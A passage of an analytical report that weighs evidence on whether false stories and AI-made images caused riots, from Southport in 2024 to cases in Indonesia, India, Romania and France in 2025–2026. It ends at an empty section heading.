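In the Indian and Mexican mob attacks, crowds killed the people they suspected. In Southport, in north-west England, the police had already detained the attacker when false stories about him spread, so the stories could lead to violence only by turning anger about his crime against other people, mainly Muslims and asylum seekers.

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old with a knife attacked a children's dance class in Southport. He killed three girls, Bebe King, Elsie Dot Stancombe and Alice da Silva Aguiar, and injured ten other people. A riot broke out there the next evening, and over the following week disorder spread to towns and cities across England and to Belfast.

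### From a LinkedIn post to a riot

The times for the first two days come mainly from the BBC's *How a deleted LinkedIn post was weaponised and seen by millions* and *From rumours to riots* (2024), an analysis by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, shortly before noon | The attack |
| Just after 13:00 | Police announce that they have detained a male and seized a knife |
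| About 15:00 | A local man writes on LinkedIn that a "migrant" carried out the attack |
| 16:23 | Upuknews, a news site based in India, calls the LinkedIn post "confirmed" |
| 16:49 | A false name, "Ali Al-Shakati", appears on X |
| 17:25 | Police say the suspect is a 17-year-old from a village in Lancashire |
| About 18:00 | Someone sets up a Telegram group, Southport Wake Up, which calls a protest for the next evening |
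| Shortly after 19:00 | Police say the suspect was born in Cardiff |
| 30 July, midday | Police say the name is false |
| 30 July, about 20:00 | The protest turns into a riot |
| 31 July | Disorder in Manchester, Aldershot and elsewhere |
| 1 August | A judge allows the press to name the suspect, Axel Rudakubana |
| 2–5 August | The most widespread disorder, including in Sunderland, Liverpool, Hull and Rotherham |

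The claim that the attacker was a migrant appeared about two hours before the false name. The man who posted it told the BBC he was repeating what he had heard. Only a few hundred people saw his post before LinkedIn removed it, but screenshots had more than three million views on X.

Bernie Spofforth posted the false name on X. According to the ISD, her post seems to have been the first to claim that the attacker had arrived by boat the previous year as an asylum seeker and was on an "MI6 watch list". MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, does not handle domestic terrorism. Spofforth told the BBC that she had copied the name from another post, since deleted. Police arrested her and later released her without charge.

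The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) gives the usual figures for the story's reach. It reports that false or unfounded claims about the attacker had 155 million views on X between 29 July and 9 August, and that people saw the false name 420,000 times across social media, with a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people. The 420,000 is probably a count of posts, because the ISD found a single post containing the name that had 1.4 million views by 31 July. Potential reach adds up the followers of everyone who mentioned the name, and the total is about 25 times the population of the United Kingdom.

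The 155 million also includes views from after the first riot, which cannot have helped to cause it. *Fanning the Flames* (Shah, 2024) cites the researcher Marc Owen Jones's count of at least 27 million views by 30 July for posts stating or speculating that the attacker was Muslim, a migrant, a refugee or a foreigner. If the two counts cover similar posts, roughly a sixth of the views came before or around the time of the first riot, and the riots may have caused many of the rest.

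### What the false story explains

The timing is consistent with the false story having caused the protest. Southport Wake Up appeared about three hours after the LinkedIn post and one hour after the name. Accounts that advertised the protest on X blamed the murders on mass migration.

The false story best explains why the crowd attacked a mosque. The protest was on St Luke's Road, a natural place for any gathering because it is next to the scene of the stabbing. Southport's mosque is also there, and rioters attacked it, fought the police and chanted insults about Allah. The attacker was the British-born son of Rwandan parents, and the claim that he was a Muslim had no basis. The ISD notes that the four most widely shared posts with the false name all mentioned his supposed religion.

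The police told the public that the name was wrong and where the suspect was born, but they did not address the claim about his religion. British law restricts what the police can publish about suspects under 18 and about evidence before a trial. According to the Commons committee, the police and prosecutors discussed releasing information about his religious background because of hate crimes against Muslims, but did not release it. Someone who had read both corrections could still have believed that the attacker was a Muslim born in Wales.

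Even without the false story, some people would probably have blamed immigration, because the suspect's parents were immigrants, and a protest might have followed. But a mosque would have been a less obvious target, so the false story was probably necessary for the Southport riot in the form it took. The evidence for this is limited to the crowd's choice of target and its slogans, and there is no comparable town where the same murders happened without the rumour.

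False stories of this kind were common that summer. According to Hyphen's *Inside the far right disinformation networks that fuelled the UK riots* (2024), false rumours the day before the Southport killings blamed Somalis for a fatal attack on a woman in Suffolk. Europe Invasion, an anti-immigrant account on X, and a leader of the far-right party Britain First helped spread them. No riot followed these rumours. The murder of three young girls in Southport made people far angrier and gave a similar rumour an audience the Suffolk one lacked.

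### The riots after the correction

The violence continued after the court named Rudakubana on 1 August. The following weekend, crowds attacked hotels housing asylum seekers in Rotherham and Tamworth, and rioters in Liverpool set a library on fire. This does not prove that the false story no longer mattered by then, or that it never had.

Some of the later rioters may not have heard the correction, or may not have believed it. Melanie Dawes, the chief executive of the communications regulator Ofcom, told the government in a letter that the false identity kept spreading on some platforms in the three days before the real one became public (Dawes, 2024). The ISD found TikTok still suggesting a search for the false name about nine hours after the police had rejected it. Other rioters may have known the truth and rioted over immigration in general.

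The first riot could also have encouraged the later ones. A YouTube livestream of it had nearly 200,000 views within 16 hours, so people in other towns could see that others were willing to fight the police. Researchers who modelled the French riots of 2005 found that unrest spread in much this way after a single trigger. The day of the week matters too, because the murders happened on a Monday and the worst disorder came at the weekend, when more people were free to attend.

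If the false story caused the first riot and that riot caused others, the story indirectly caused riots by people who no longer believed it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the Southport riot would not have happened without the story, and a 50% chance that a given later riot would not have happened without the one in Southport. If these chances are independent, there is a 35% chance that the story was necessary for the later riot by this route. The inputs are guesses, but the example shows why the story is less likely to have been necessary for the later riots than for the first.

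The false story does little to explain where the later riots happened, because people could read it anywhere in the country. *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*, a summary by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, says that most participants lived locally. For the first part of its review, the inspectorate chose eight police forces whose areas had seen violent disorder, from Northumbria to Devon and Cornwall. That choice makes sense for studying policing, but it leaves out a comparison with similar towns that stayed calm.

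Some of the conditions for the riots were in place before the murders. *Midsummer riots report*, Rowe's summary of the inspectorate's first report, lists disorder at asylum hotels in 2023 and violence in London that November among the evidence that the police had underestimated the risk. Police leaders also admitted that they should have mobilised officers nationally sooner.

Verma, Sear and colleagues (2025) argue in *City riots fed by transnational and trans-topic web-of-influence* that a shared false story cannot explain why riots began almost simultaneously in unconnected cities. They point instead to online far-right networks. They mapped online communities linked to Patriotic Alternative, a British white nationalist group, and found that in the two years before the riots it had built a network of regional chapters connected to national and foreign far-right channels. Ten of the 20 city-based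 chapters used Telegram.

That argument is weak because a story that reaches the whole country at once could start riots in many places at once. The riots were also not simultaneous, but spread over about a week. Verma and colleagues say that Ofcom's investigation pointed to strategic use of social media by far-right groups, but Dawes's letter does not name any such groups. Verma and colleagues also do not test whether cities with a chapter were more likely to riot. They do show that a network able to pass on calls for protest existed before anyone invented the Southport story, but they say they did not measure the network's effect on the riots.

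### What the official inquiries found

The Commons committee concluded that online activity "played a key part in driving the unrest and violence". Dawes reported a "clear connection" between online activity and the disorder. HMICFRS was more cautious, saying that the causes were complex and that the speed and volume of online content "further fuelled" the spread.

These findings cover all online activity, including threats, livestreams, opinions about immigration, and posts giving the times and places of protests. Dawes describes closed groups, some with thousands of members, that identified targets for arson. An instruction to burn a particular hotel does not depend on a false name. Some of the people convicted for their posts had spread false information, but others had made threats or stirred up racial hatred. The inquiries therefore provide stronger evidence that social media contributed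 to the riots than that a falsehood did.

The inquiries also relied on different evidence. The committee set out to study social media, and witnesses warned it against blaming the platforms alone. One compared blaming X to blaming a carrier pigeon for its message. Ofcom relied on civil society groups and confidential information from technology companies. HMICFRS interviewed more than 330 people from across the police service, who knew a good deal about the disorder but were not a sample of the rioters.

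HMICFRS found no conclusive evidence that any specific group had planned and coordinated the disorder. That seems to conflict with an early police statement, reported by the ISD, that supporters of the English Defence League, a far-right movement, had organised the Southport protest. The BBC also reports that an activist from Patriotic Alternative shared the Southport poster and later dozens of other protest locations. The accounts are compatible if individuals without a common leadership published times and places, and local people decided whether to come. Such posts often failed. On 7 August police prepared for more than 100 gatherings, but most did not take place or drew far more counter-protesters than rioters.

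Convictions for violent disorder are weak evidence of what the offenders believed, or whether they had even seen the false name. About Manchester's *Parliament committee finds no evidence of two tier policing* reports more than 1,500 arrests. Jersey Evening Post's *More than 250 people sentenced for offences linked to recent disorder* reports that courts had sentenced at least 252 people by 12 September 2024, the youngest aged 12 and the oldest 69. HMICFRS said that the disorder was mainly unrelated to participants' ideology or political views. This is hard to reconcile with the attacks on mosques and asylum hotels, although a person can join a crowd for excitement without having chosen its target.

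Some academic work makes stronger claims than its evidence supports. *When Lies Go Viral*, an article on the riots, describes a cycle in which falsehoods online "sparked real-world violence". It analyses 40 news reports, investigations and official texts, and excludes material unconnected to the online environment. This sample can show how the story moved between platforms, but it could hardly have shown that the riots mainly had other causes.

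Others treat the story as one of several causes. A few days after the killings, Full Fact (2024) called the rumours about the suspect's identity "only one factor". Shah calls misinformation the heart of the protests but attributes the violence to years of hostility towards Muslims and immigrants.

### Did AI images spark the riots?

The published description of the London School of Economics video *How fake AI images sparked the Southport riots* (2025) says that false visuals spread online and "ignited real-world violence", but it gives no dates for the visuals.

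The Commons committee describes two images, both probably made with AI, that Meta's Oversight Board examined. One showed a giant man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing Muslim men. The other showed Muslim men chasing a blonde toddler in a Union Jack T-shirt. The board overturned Meta's decision to leave both online. The committee dates the images only to the period of the unrest, so they are not evidence of what came before the first riot.

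*The Guardian* reported at the time that Europe Invasion had posted a similar picture earlier, less than three hours after the stabbing. It showed men in Muslim dress, one with a knife, behind a crying child outside Parliament. The post had about 900,000 views within days. At least one AI image was therefore online more than a day before the riot, so the timing does not rule it out as a cause.

The content of the pictures is a better reason to doubt the claim. None of them showed the suspect or the dance class, and a giant chasing people down a street does not look like a real event. Someone who saw the picture of the crying child would have had to learn elsewhere that the attacker was supposedly Muslim. That accusation spread as text, in a LinkedIn screenshot with more than three times as many views. The pictures may have made some people angrier, but without them the story and the time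 and place of the protest would have been the same.

AI may also have helped to write one of the false reports. The committee cites an analyst who suspected that Channel3 Now, an obscure website that published the false name and later apologised, had used generative AI to collect material from news and social media. Even if the analyst is right, the site was repeating a name that was already on X, according to the ISD.

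### Riots after real crimes

Other riots have followed real crimes or criminal charges and involved much less false information. On 23 November 2023 a man stabbed three young children and a care worker outside a school in central Dublin. Rumours spread that he was an illegal immigrant, but the man police arrested was an Irish citizen, born in Algeria, who had lived in Ireland for about 20 years. A voice message told people to come to the city centre at seven o'clock, armed and with their faces covered, and to attack foreigners. That evening rioters burned a tram, buses and police cars and looted shops.

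The rumour about the man's legal status was false, but he was born abroad, and that was enough for people who wanted to blame immigrants. The riot also began within hours, whereas the one in Southport took about 32 hours to start, so a fast response does not require a false story.

In Ballymena, Northern Ireland, police charged two 14-year-old boys with the attempted rape of a teenage girl in June 2025. The boys appeared in court on 9 June with a Romanian interpreter, and that evening a peaceful gathering gave way to attacks on the homes of immigrants. The violence lasted several nights and spread to other towns. Prosecutors dropped the charges in November, but the accusation was not fabricated media, because it came from a court case and the interpreter's presence was enough to link the boys to a foreign country.

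In July 2025 attackers beat a 68-year-old man in Torre Pacheco, a town in south-eastern Spain where many North African immigrants work in farming. A video that supposedly showed the assault then circulated widely, but the victim said he was not the man in it. A far-right Telegram group called for a "hunt" for immigrants, and groups with sticks roamed the town over several nights. As in Muzaffarnagar, people shared recycled footage as a video of a real attack. The video may have brought more people out, but the assault and the call for a hunt did not depend on it.

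The most similar case in 2026 was in Belfast, where disorder began on 9 June after Stephen Ogilvie was seriously injured in a knife attack. The Journal's *People forced to flee their homes as cars and houses torched* (2026) describes masked young men attacking homes and businesses. The violence lasted two nights, and on the third only small groups blocked roads, according to The Irish Times' *Belfast unrest likened to the ‘worst of the Troubles’* (2026).

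People organised the protests largely in public. Raymond (2026), in *'Civil war is coming'*, reports that they planned the protests online, and that the far-right activist Tommy Robinson and Elon Musk, the owner of X, promoted them. In The Irish Times' *The X factor* (2026), the police describe notable coordination on social media from inside Northern Ireland and from outside the island. The stabbing was real, whatever false claims also circulated.

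Before the Belfast riots, people shared AI-generated pictures of the British and Irish flags side by side, apparently to suggest that the city's two main communities were united. Connell (2026), in *How did an attack in a nationalist part of Belfast lead to rioting*, observes that loyalists, the most committed supporters of union with Britain, were at the centre of the disturbances, although the stabbing took place in an area that mostly favours a united Ireland. If the pictures were meant to bring out both communities equally, they failed. Existing local networks seem to be a better guide to who rioted than the pictures.

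### False stories without a real crime

In September 2024, politicians in the United States repeated a false story that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were stealing and eating pets. Donald Trump told it during a televised presidential debate that about 67 million people watched. The broadcast reached far more people at once than an anonymous post could, and each viewer knew that others were watching. The city received dozens of bomb threats, which closed schools and public buildings. A few far-right activists marched, but there was no riot.

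The story probably caused the threats, since they followed it closely and singled out an otherwise little-known city. But a riot needs a local crowd, while one person can make a bomb threat from anywhere, and Ohio's governor said that many of the threats came from abroad. Residents may also have seen a danger to pets as less serious than an attack on children, and the governor sent state police to guard the schools. One case is not enough to determine which of these factors prevented a riot.

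In early July 2014, a report spread online that the Muslim owners of a tea shop in Mandalay, Myanmar, had raped a Buddhist employee. Ashin Wirathu, a nationalist monk with a large following, shared it on Facebook. A crowd gathered at the shop, and two men, one Buddhist and one Muslim, died over two nights of violence. The employee later admitted that she had made the accusation for money.

Without the accusation, nobody would have had a reason to gather at that tea shop that night, so the accusation's probability of necessity for this riot is high. It is much lower for the outcome that at least one anti-Muslim riot happened in Myanmar that year. In March 2013, a real quarrel in a gold shop had led to far deadlier riots in Meiktila, a town in the same region.

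The violence in Mandalay stopped after the government blocked Facebook, but the government also imposed a curfew at about the same time and put more police on the streets. The end of the riot is therefore weak evidence that the block worked. Shutdowns elsewhere are hard to assess for the same reason.

### What the comparison can support

| Case | Real crime or charge | False content | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
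| Dublin, 2023 | Stabbing of four people | Rumour about the attacker's legal status | Riot the same evening |
| Southport, 2024 | Murder of three girls | Invented name, religion and asylum claim | Riot the next day, then a week of disorder elsewhere |
| Ballymena, 2025 | Charge of attempted rape | Little | Several nights |
| Torre Pacheco, 2025 | Assault on an elderly man | Recycled footage | Several nights |
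| Belfast, 2026 | Knife attack | AI-made pictures of flags | Two nights |
| Springfield, 2024 | None | Invented story about pets | Bomb threats but no riot |
| Mandalay, 2014 | None | Invented rape accusation | Two nights, two deaths |

A riot of this kind can happen without an invented story, as in Ballymena, and a famous invented story does not always produce a riot, as in Springfield. A riot can also follow an accusation with no real crime behind it, as in Mandalay. The table suggests that a shocking real crime matters more than a false detail about it, because all five places with a real crime or charge had a riot, even where there was little false content.

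That last pattern is much less secure because the table lists famous cases, so it has the same selection problem as any casebook of riots. People in Europe accuse immigrants of serious crimes every week, and almost none of those accusations leads to a riot. Most false stories also fade, as the rumour in Suffolk did.

Even without this problem, there would be too few cases to estimate the risk of a riot well. False content was prominent in four of them (Southport, Torre Pacheco, Springfield and Mandalay), and three of those four had riots. If the four had been drawn at random from all such stories, the 95% confidence interval for the risk of a riot would run from about 19% to 99%. They also come from four countries with very different police forces and histories of communal violence, so a single rate might not mean much.

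To calculate a usable rate, researchers would need a list of false accusations compiled before anyone knew which would lead to violence, and a similar list of real crimes. Fact-checkers' archives come closest to the first list, although fact-checkers favour stories that already look dangerous. For the second, researchers could use police records of serious crimes and compare towns where a false story about the crime spread with towns where none did.

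## AI-made images and video in recent unrest

Since August 2025, officials and published reports have blamed violence in Indonesia, Romania and India partly on synthetic media. In France, AI-made images of invented scenes circulated after riots broke out in October 2026. Each case is stronger evidence if someone has established that AI made or altered the content, for example by finding a watermark, and if the content circulated before the violence.

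### The finance minister's house in Indonesia

On 7 August 2025 Indonesia's finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, told an audience in Bandung that low pay for teachers and lecturers was a challenge for the state's finances. She asked whether all the money should come from the state or the community should contribute. A video in which she seemed to call teachers a burden on the state then went viral. According to Tempo's *Sri Mulyani Denies Video Calling Teachers State Burden* (2025), on 19 August she denied saying this and called the video "a result of deepfake". In the early hours of 31 August, looters ransacked her home on the edge of Jakarta.

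The video therefore came first, by at least 12 days, but AI's part in it is uncertain. Sri Mulyani also said that the video was spliced together from clips of her speech, which doesn't require AI. Antara, the state news agency, reports that her ministry called it both a deepfake and an edited excerpt. Her genuine remarks had already caused offence, so she also had a reason to prefer the word "deepfake".

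The video did not bring a crowd to the finance minister's home in the nine days after her denial. On 28 August an armoured police vehicle struck and killed Affan Kurniawan, a motorcycle taxi driver, during a protest in Jakarta. ARY News' *Indonesian finance minister's home looted as protest anger grows* (2025) describes the demonstrations that followed as the biggest and most violent of Prabowo Subianto's presidency. Protesters were already angry about perks for members of parliament. According to the Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (APSN, 2025), rioters raided the homes of four lawmakers the same weekend the minister's home was looted.

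A fake video of the minister cannot explain the raids on those four homes. One of the lawmakers, Surya Utama, had been the subject of a different false video, an old clip of him dancing, with a new caption implying that he was mocking people angry about parliamentary pay. Recycled footage and a supposed deepfake preceded the same kind of attack within days of each other.

Ika Idris, a social media researcher at Monash University, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Elites vs. Ordinary People* that both videos spread because they fitted existing grievances, and that the denials failed for the same reason. Even university professors shared the minister's video. Her team analysed 13,780 posts and found that anger peaked between 28 and 30 August, after the driver's death.

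The looting may also have been partly organised. Investortrust's *Looting at Finance Minister Sri Mulyani's Home Reveals Coordinated Pattern* (2025) cites a guard who said that people came in two waves, at about one and three in the morning, and that the crowds seemed to act on signals.

The riots would almost certainly have happened without the video, but it is less clear whether looters would have gone to her house. Asia News Network's *Angry mobs ransack, loot Indonesian officials’ homes as unrest escalates* reports a backlash over her real remarks as well as the video, and another APSN (2025) report adds that she had equated taxes with alms. The video turned a clumsy question about funding into a plain insult, so it may have made her more of a target than she already was.

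### The ambulance at Recea-Cristur

In August 2026, TikTok users had been reviving an old legend about black ambulances that steal children. On 8 August, an ambulance crew stopped in Recea-Cristur, a village in north-western Romania, to ask the way to a patient's address. Soon afterwards, two cars deliberately blocked the ambulance while it was carrying a patient to hospital, Dumitrescu (2026) reports in *Seven Romanians placed in detention after attacking an ambulance in Cluj County*. Six men and a woman went into pre-trial detention over the attack.

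The attack resembles the one in Rainpada, where villagers killed strangers they took for kidnappers. The crew were outsiders, and asking for directions does not normally provoke an attack, so this one probably would not have happened without the rumour.

The evidence that AI contributed is much weaker. It comes from *AI-Generated Misinformation Sparks Violent Attack on Ambulance Crew in Romania*, an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Software writes the monitor's summaries, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official view. The entry calls AI's role "pivotal", but it does not identify any image or explain how anyone knew that AI had made one. The legend frightened parents before image generators existed, so it could have spread without them, though a vivid picture could have helped to revive it.

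Entries in the same monitor need checking against their dates. Its summary of the Indonesian video, *Deepfake Video Falsely Portrays Indonesian Finance Minister, Spreads Misinformation* (2025), dates from 20 August, eleven days before the looting. It records public outrage and damage to the minister's reputation but no violence, so counting it as a case of AI-incited violence would mean adding the later looting to what it reports.

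### The mosque in Ujjain

In September 2026 a court allowed the authorities in Ujjain, in central India, to remove part of the century-old Shahi Masjid so they could widen a road before a Hindu festival in 2028. Protests began on Saturday 26 September. *Ujjain on edge after stone-pelting on cops over mosque removal drive* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that on Sunday night the mosque's committee and Muslim religious leaders agreed to remove the section themselves. Protesters went home and the earthmovers reportedly withdrew. At about 9:30 on Monday morning, groups of young men near the mosque threw stones at the police, who fired tear gas.

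The police blamed social media, according to Nai Dunia's Hindi report *उज्जैन में अफवाहों से फैला उपद्रव* (2026). They say that on Sunday a man used Instagram to call people to a square near the mosque, and that another video asked people to come to the mosque at two in the morning. They say a third man posted on Monday morning that the police had arrived with an earthmover and that everyone should hurry there. The police also accuse several account holders of using AI to make false content. According to Jagran (2026), another Hindi news outlet, some posts claimed that the authorities were demolishing the whole mosque, and compared this with the destruction of the mosque in Ayodhya in 1992.

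The calls to gather are the posts most likely to have affected the size of the crowd. They gave a place and sometimes a time, which anyone with a phone can post without AI. The demolition was real, but the posts falsified its extent.

That falsehood could still have mattered, because if protesters had accepted a deal to remove one section, a claim that the whole building was coming down would have given them a reason to return. But some people may have rejected the deal. The state leader of a Muslim political party accused unnamed people of trading the mosque away to protect their own interests. Police also told Nai Dunia that people had been gathering at the mosque since Sunday night, which is hard to reconcile with the report that protesters had dispersed.

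The published accounts do not include when the allegedly AI-made items appeared or how the police identified them. The police were still investigating the posts' role a day after the clashes. They also had an interest in blaming the posts, because doing so shifts attention from a contested demolition to the people who lied about it.

### France, October 2026

In France, protests over education and living costs grew into widespread riots on 17 October 2026. The next day an account on X posted a picture of an elderly couple in their underwear near masked rioters. Lead Stories found in its fact-check, *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026), that the picture contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that several companies' AI tools add to their output. OpenAI's checking tool confirmed that OpenAI software had made the picture.

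The picture may be a fabricated image of a real crime, much like the false photograph of Maduro in custody. During the riots a journalist had said on French television that, according to police messages, robbers had left a couple in their eighties almost naked in the Place de la République. Nobody has verified this account.

Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) found the same watermark in a picture of protesters with flags and fireworks. Lee and Summers report that a separate fake video of "illegal migrants" hanging a Palestinian flag on the Eiffel Tower passed six million views on X. They also found that people were sharing two genuine videos as scenes of looting in France. One showed a 2023 raid on a Nike shop in Los Angeles, and the other showed street vendors in Madrid and was filmed before the riots.

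These posts came too late to start the rioting and are unlikely to have prolonged it much. People in Paris could easily check whether migrants had put a flag on the Eiffel Tower, so those most likely to believe the video were abroad. The fakes also gave the rioters no new grievance, because they portrayed the rioters themselves. The fakes might have provoked attacks on Muslims, but the recorded effects were political. Donald Trump blamed Muslim migrants for the riots without evidence, and President Emmanuel Macron complained that foreign leaders were sometimes naively repeating AI-made content. According to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Krise in Frankreich* (2026), Macron saw no direct foreign interference in the riots themselves.

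| Case | Evidence of AI use | Timing of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2025 | The minister's word, though she also described splicing | At least 12 days before the looting |
| Recea-Cristur, 2026 | A machine-written summary | The rumour came first, but the images have no known date |
| Ujjain, 2026 | A police accusation | Calls to gather came first, but the AI items have no known time |
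| France, 2026 | Watermarks and detection tools | After the riots began |

Only one case has firm evidence of AI, and the content there came too late to start the violence. False or exaggerated claims preceded the violence in three cases, but the evidence that they involved AI is weak. Southport fits neither description exactly, because one AI picture appeared before the riot there, but the accusation itself spread as text.

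The pattern partly reflects how investigators detect AI. The French fakes carried watermarks because people made them with well-known tools. Tools that don't add watermarks leave less evidence, and people may not save a clip shared in a village messaging group. So the lack of proof in the other three cases doesn't show that AI played no part.

### AI fakes without a riot

Lists like this one leave out most AI fakes because no violence follows them. The 112 AI-related items in the study by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues are a more useful sample because Full Fact chose them for checking without knowing whether violence would follow.

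Their test of harm asks, in order, whether an item is false, whether people believe it, and whether those who believe it can act on it. An item is excluded at the first question it fails. A picture of a sports car that had supposedly survived the Los Angeles wildfires failed because believing it could not lead to anything of consequence. A video of a cruise ship dumping sewage had more than 1.8 million views, but most commenters recognised it as fake. Many people believed a fake video of Hurricane Melissa, but most of them lived too far from the storm's path to act on it.

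Of the 46 items that passed, only two raised a specific risk of triggering or justifying unrest. One was a February 2025 picture, shared by Elon Musk, of a masked "migrant mob" with axes in a Birmingham hospital. The other showed "British vigilantes" slashing migrants' boats and could have encouraged people to imitate them.

An item's view count was a poor indicator of its potential for harm. Twenty-two items had at least a million views, and more than half of those had little or no potential for specific harm. The most viewed, with over 11 million, showed fictional characters at a protest in Turkey.

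In its original checks, Full Fact was unequivocal about the use of AI in only 33 of the 112 cases, and called it "almost certain" or similar in another 13. The ratings also depend on judgement, which can vary between raters, although the team reviewed the results for consistency. More importantly, an item counts as potentially harmful only if earlier research has linked similar claims to similar harm. For unrest, that research includes studies of Southport and the WhatsApp killings. The ratings therefore inherit any errors those studies made about cause, and are not independent evidence that AI fakes lead to riots.

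If none of the 112 items led to a riot, the upper end of the 95% confidence range for the risk per item would be about 2.6%, because a higher risk would give less than a 5% chance of seeing no riots. Even at that limit, a typical fake would be unlikely to cause a riot, but 1,000 similar items would be expected to produce about 26. The true rate is probably much lower, but a sample of this size cannot show how much lower. The sample is also an imperfect guide to fakes in general, because fact-checkers prefer claims that look important.

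### What AI changes at each step

AI has changed how fakes are made more than it has changed any later step towards violence. Confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of Full Fact's checks during the study, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues say the figure would have been 8% a year earlier. Thirty of the items falsely announced government measures, such as fines or limits on personal freedom. Many imitated the voice of the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, and followed a nearly identical template, which can be reused to make another announcement with almost no effort.

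Relabelling existing footage, such as a video of a raid in Los Angeles, already took only seconds, so AI makes fabrication easier mainly when no existing footage shows the scene. The story about the couple in Paris was on television on the evening of 17 October, and an AI-made picture of them was online the next day. It showed two undressed pensioners among rioters, and a real picture of such a scene would have been hard to find.

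A resident who reads a hundred posts in an evening will still read about a hundred if the number of fakes grows tenfold. The effect of the extra fakes therefore depends on whether they displace other false posts or true ones, and on whether recommendation systems favour them.

AI can also make a fake more realistic, which affects whether people believe it. Visible or audible flaws gave away 68 of the 112 items, though Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues say such flaws are becoming less common. Even specialists find audio hard to judge, partly because a skilled human impersonator can produce the same result. AI systems can also wrongly identify a fake as genuine. After a knife attack on an English train in November 2025, Full Fact found that the chatbot Grok and Google's AI summaries were presenting AI-made pictures as real images of the attack.

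The change most relevant to mob attacks is that AI can tailor a fake to a specific place and person. The Karachi clip could spread a general fear of kidnappers, but it could not portray a particular neighbour as one. With a few photographs, AI can put a real shopkeeper or teacher into an invented crime scene on a recognisable street. Such a fake both makes an accusation and identifies a target, so fewer real events could have the same effect.

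So far there is little sign that people often use AI in this way to start attacks. Only one of the 112 items concerned the actions of a specific private individual. Another item appeared to show Arsen Ostrovsky, a man injured in the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in December 2025, smiling as someone applied fake blood to his face. People responded with antisemitic abuse and threats, though Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found no evidence of lasting harm to his health. But national fact-checkers would rarely see an accusation that circulated in one village, so such fakes could be more common than the study suggests.

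AI seems to help least with gathering a crowd. People need to know where to go and to expect that others will come, and a person speaking to a camera could give them this information, as in the Ujjain posts. Convincing fakes might also affect the authorities. In December 2025 an AI video of a coup in France fooled an African leader into contacting Macron, according to a report that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite. A police chief who believed a similar fake about a local crowd could send officers to the wrong place or send too many, as may have happened in Baltimore.

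### Whether demand or supply limits false stories

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that AI's effects on the quantity, quality and personalisation of false content matter less than people fear.

On quantity, they argue that false stories are already plentiful and that demand limits how many people read. Most people in Western democracies see little misinformation. The small minority who consume most of it, mainly committed partisans and people who distrust institutions, can already find more than they have time to read. On quality, makers of false stories could already edit photographs and imitate news sites, but many do not bother because their audience accepts cruder work. Honest publishers can use the better tools too. On personalisation, the evidence that tailored messages persuade much better than generic ones was limited, and a tailored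 message still has to reach its target.

This view is part of an old dispute. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe how researchers after the First World War believed that mass media had powerful effects, how studies from the 1940s found that social ties mattered more, and how later work found strong effects in particular circumstances. Research on misinformation since 2016 has followed a similar course. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), by Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, supports the view that effects are limited. *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (2024), by Ullrich Ecker, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, takes the opposite side.

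The recent cases mostly fit the demand argument. The Indonesian video spread because many people already thought the elite despised them, and the French fakes suited foreign audiences who already blamed immigration. The subjects of the 112 items also closely followed the mainstream news. The growing share of AI content among fact checks does not show that people are seeing more fakes, because AI fakes could be replacing other kinds.

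However, the argument is mainly about average consumption, and a riot needs only a few hundred people in one place. Misinformation could make up a tiny part of what the average person reads and still reach enough people for a riot on one evening.

A larger supply of fakes also raises the chance that one will be exceptionally inflammatory. If, for example, one fake in 10,000 fit a local fear well enough to start an attack, a thousand fakes would have about a 10% chance of including at least one that did, and 10,000 would have about a 63% chance. This would be true even if people spent no more time on false stories than before. The calculation assumes that the extra fakes are as varied as the earlier ones and that people see them. It also doesn't account for towns where a true incident would soon have had the same effect.

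Demand for information can also exceed supply for a few hours. After the Southport murders, people wanted to know who the attacker was, but the law restricted what the police could say and no true pictures of him had appeared. The first person to offer a name or a face in such a gap has little competition. AI can provide the face, but the false name in Southport shows that text can fill the gap as well.

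Finally, years of cheap false pictures of violent migrants might increase demand for more of them, since experiments have found that people judge a claim more believable after hearing it repeatedly. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument is strongest for the immediate effect of one more fake and weaker for this slow process, which is also much harder to measure.

### Video, text and old footage

If realistic video persuades people much better than text, AI could increase the danger of violence even without increasing the number of false stories. Chloe Wittenberg, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021). They randomly assigned about 7,600 Americans to watch political videos, read transcripts of them, or see neither. Viewers were more likely than readers to believe that the events had really happened, but video changed attitudes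 and intentions only slightly more than text did.

For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed people invented scandals about a politician as deepfake video, audio or text. The videos deceived many people, but no more than the audio or text did.

Both experiments concern American politics, where many people already have firm opinions. When a stranger is accused of taking a child, people's general views on kidnapping matter less than whether they believe one has just happened nearby. Video's advantage in making events believable could therefore matter more for a mob attack than for an election, though neither experiment tested this.

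Realism also matters less if a fake can influence people who know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfakes of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some viewers who were warned that the video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt. This is consistent with the outrage that continued after the Indonesian minister's denial. It also suggests that labels on AI content will reduce the harm but not eliminate it.

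AI lets the maker of a fake choose the scene, the place and the face. It has no advantage in realism over recycled footage, which shows something that really happened. The video that spread before the Muzaffarnagar riots, for example, showed real men dying. AI should therefore make more difference when a fake must identify a particular culprit than when it only has to make people angry at a group.

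### Doubt about real footage

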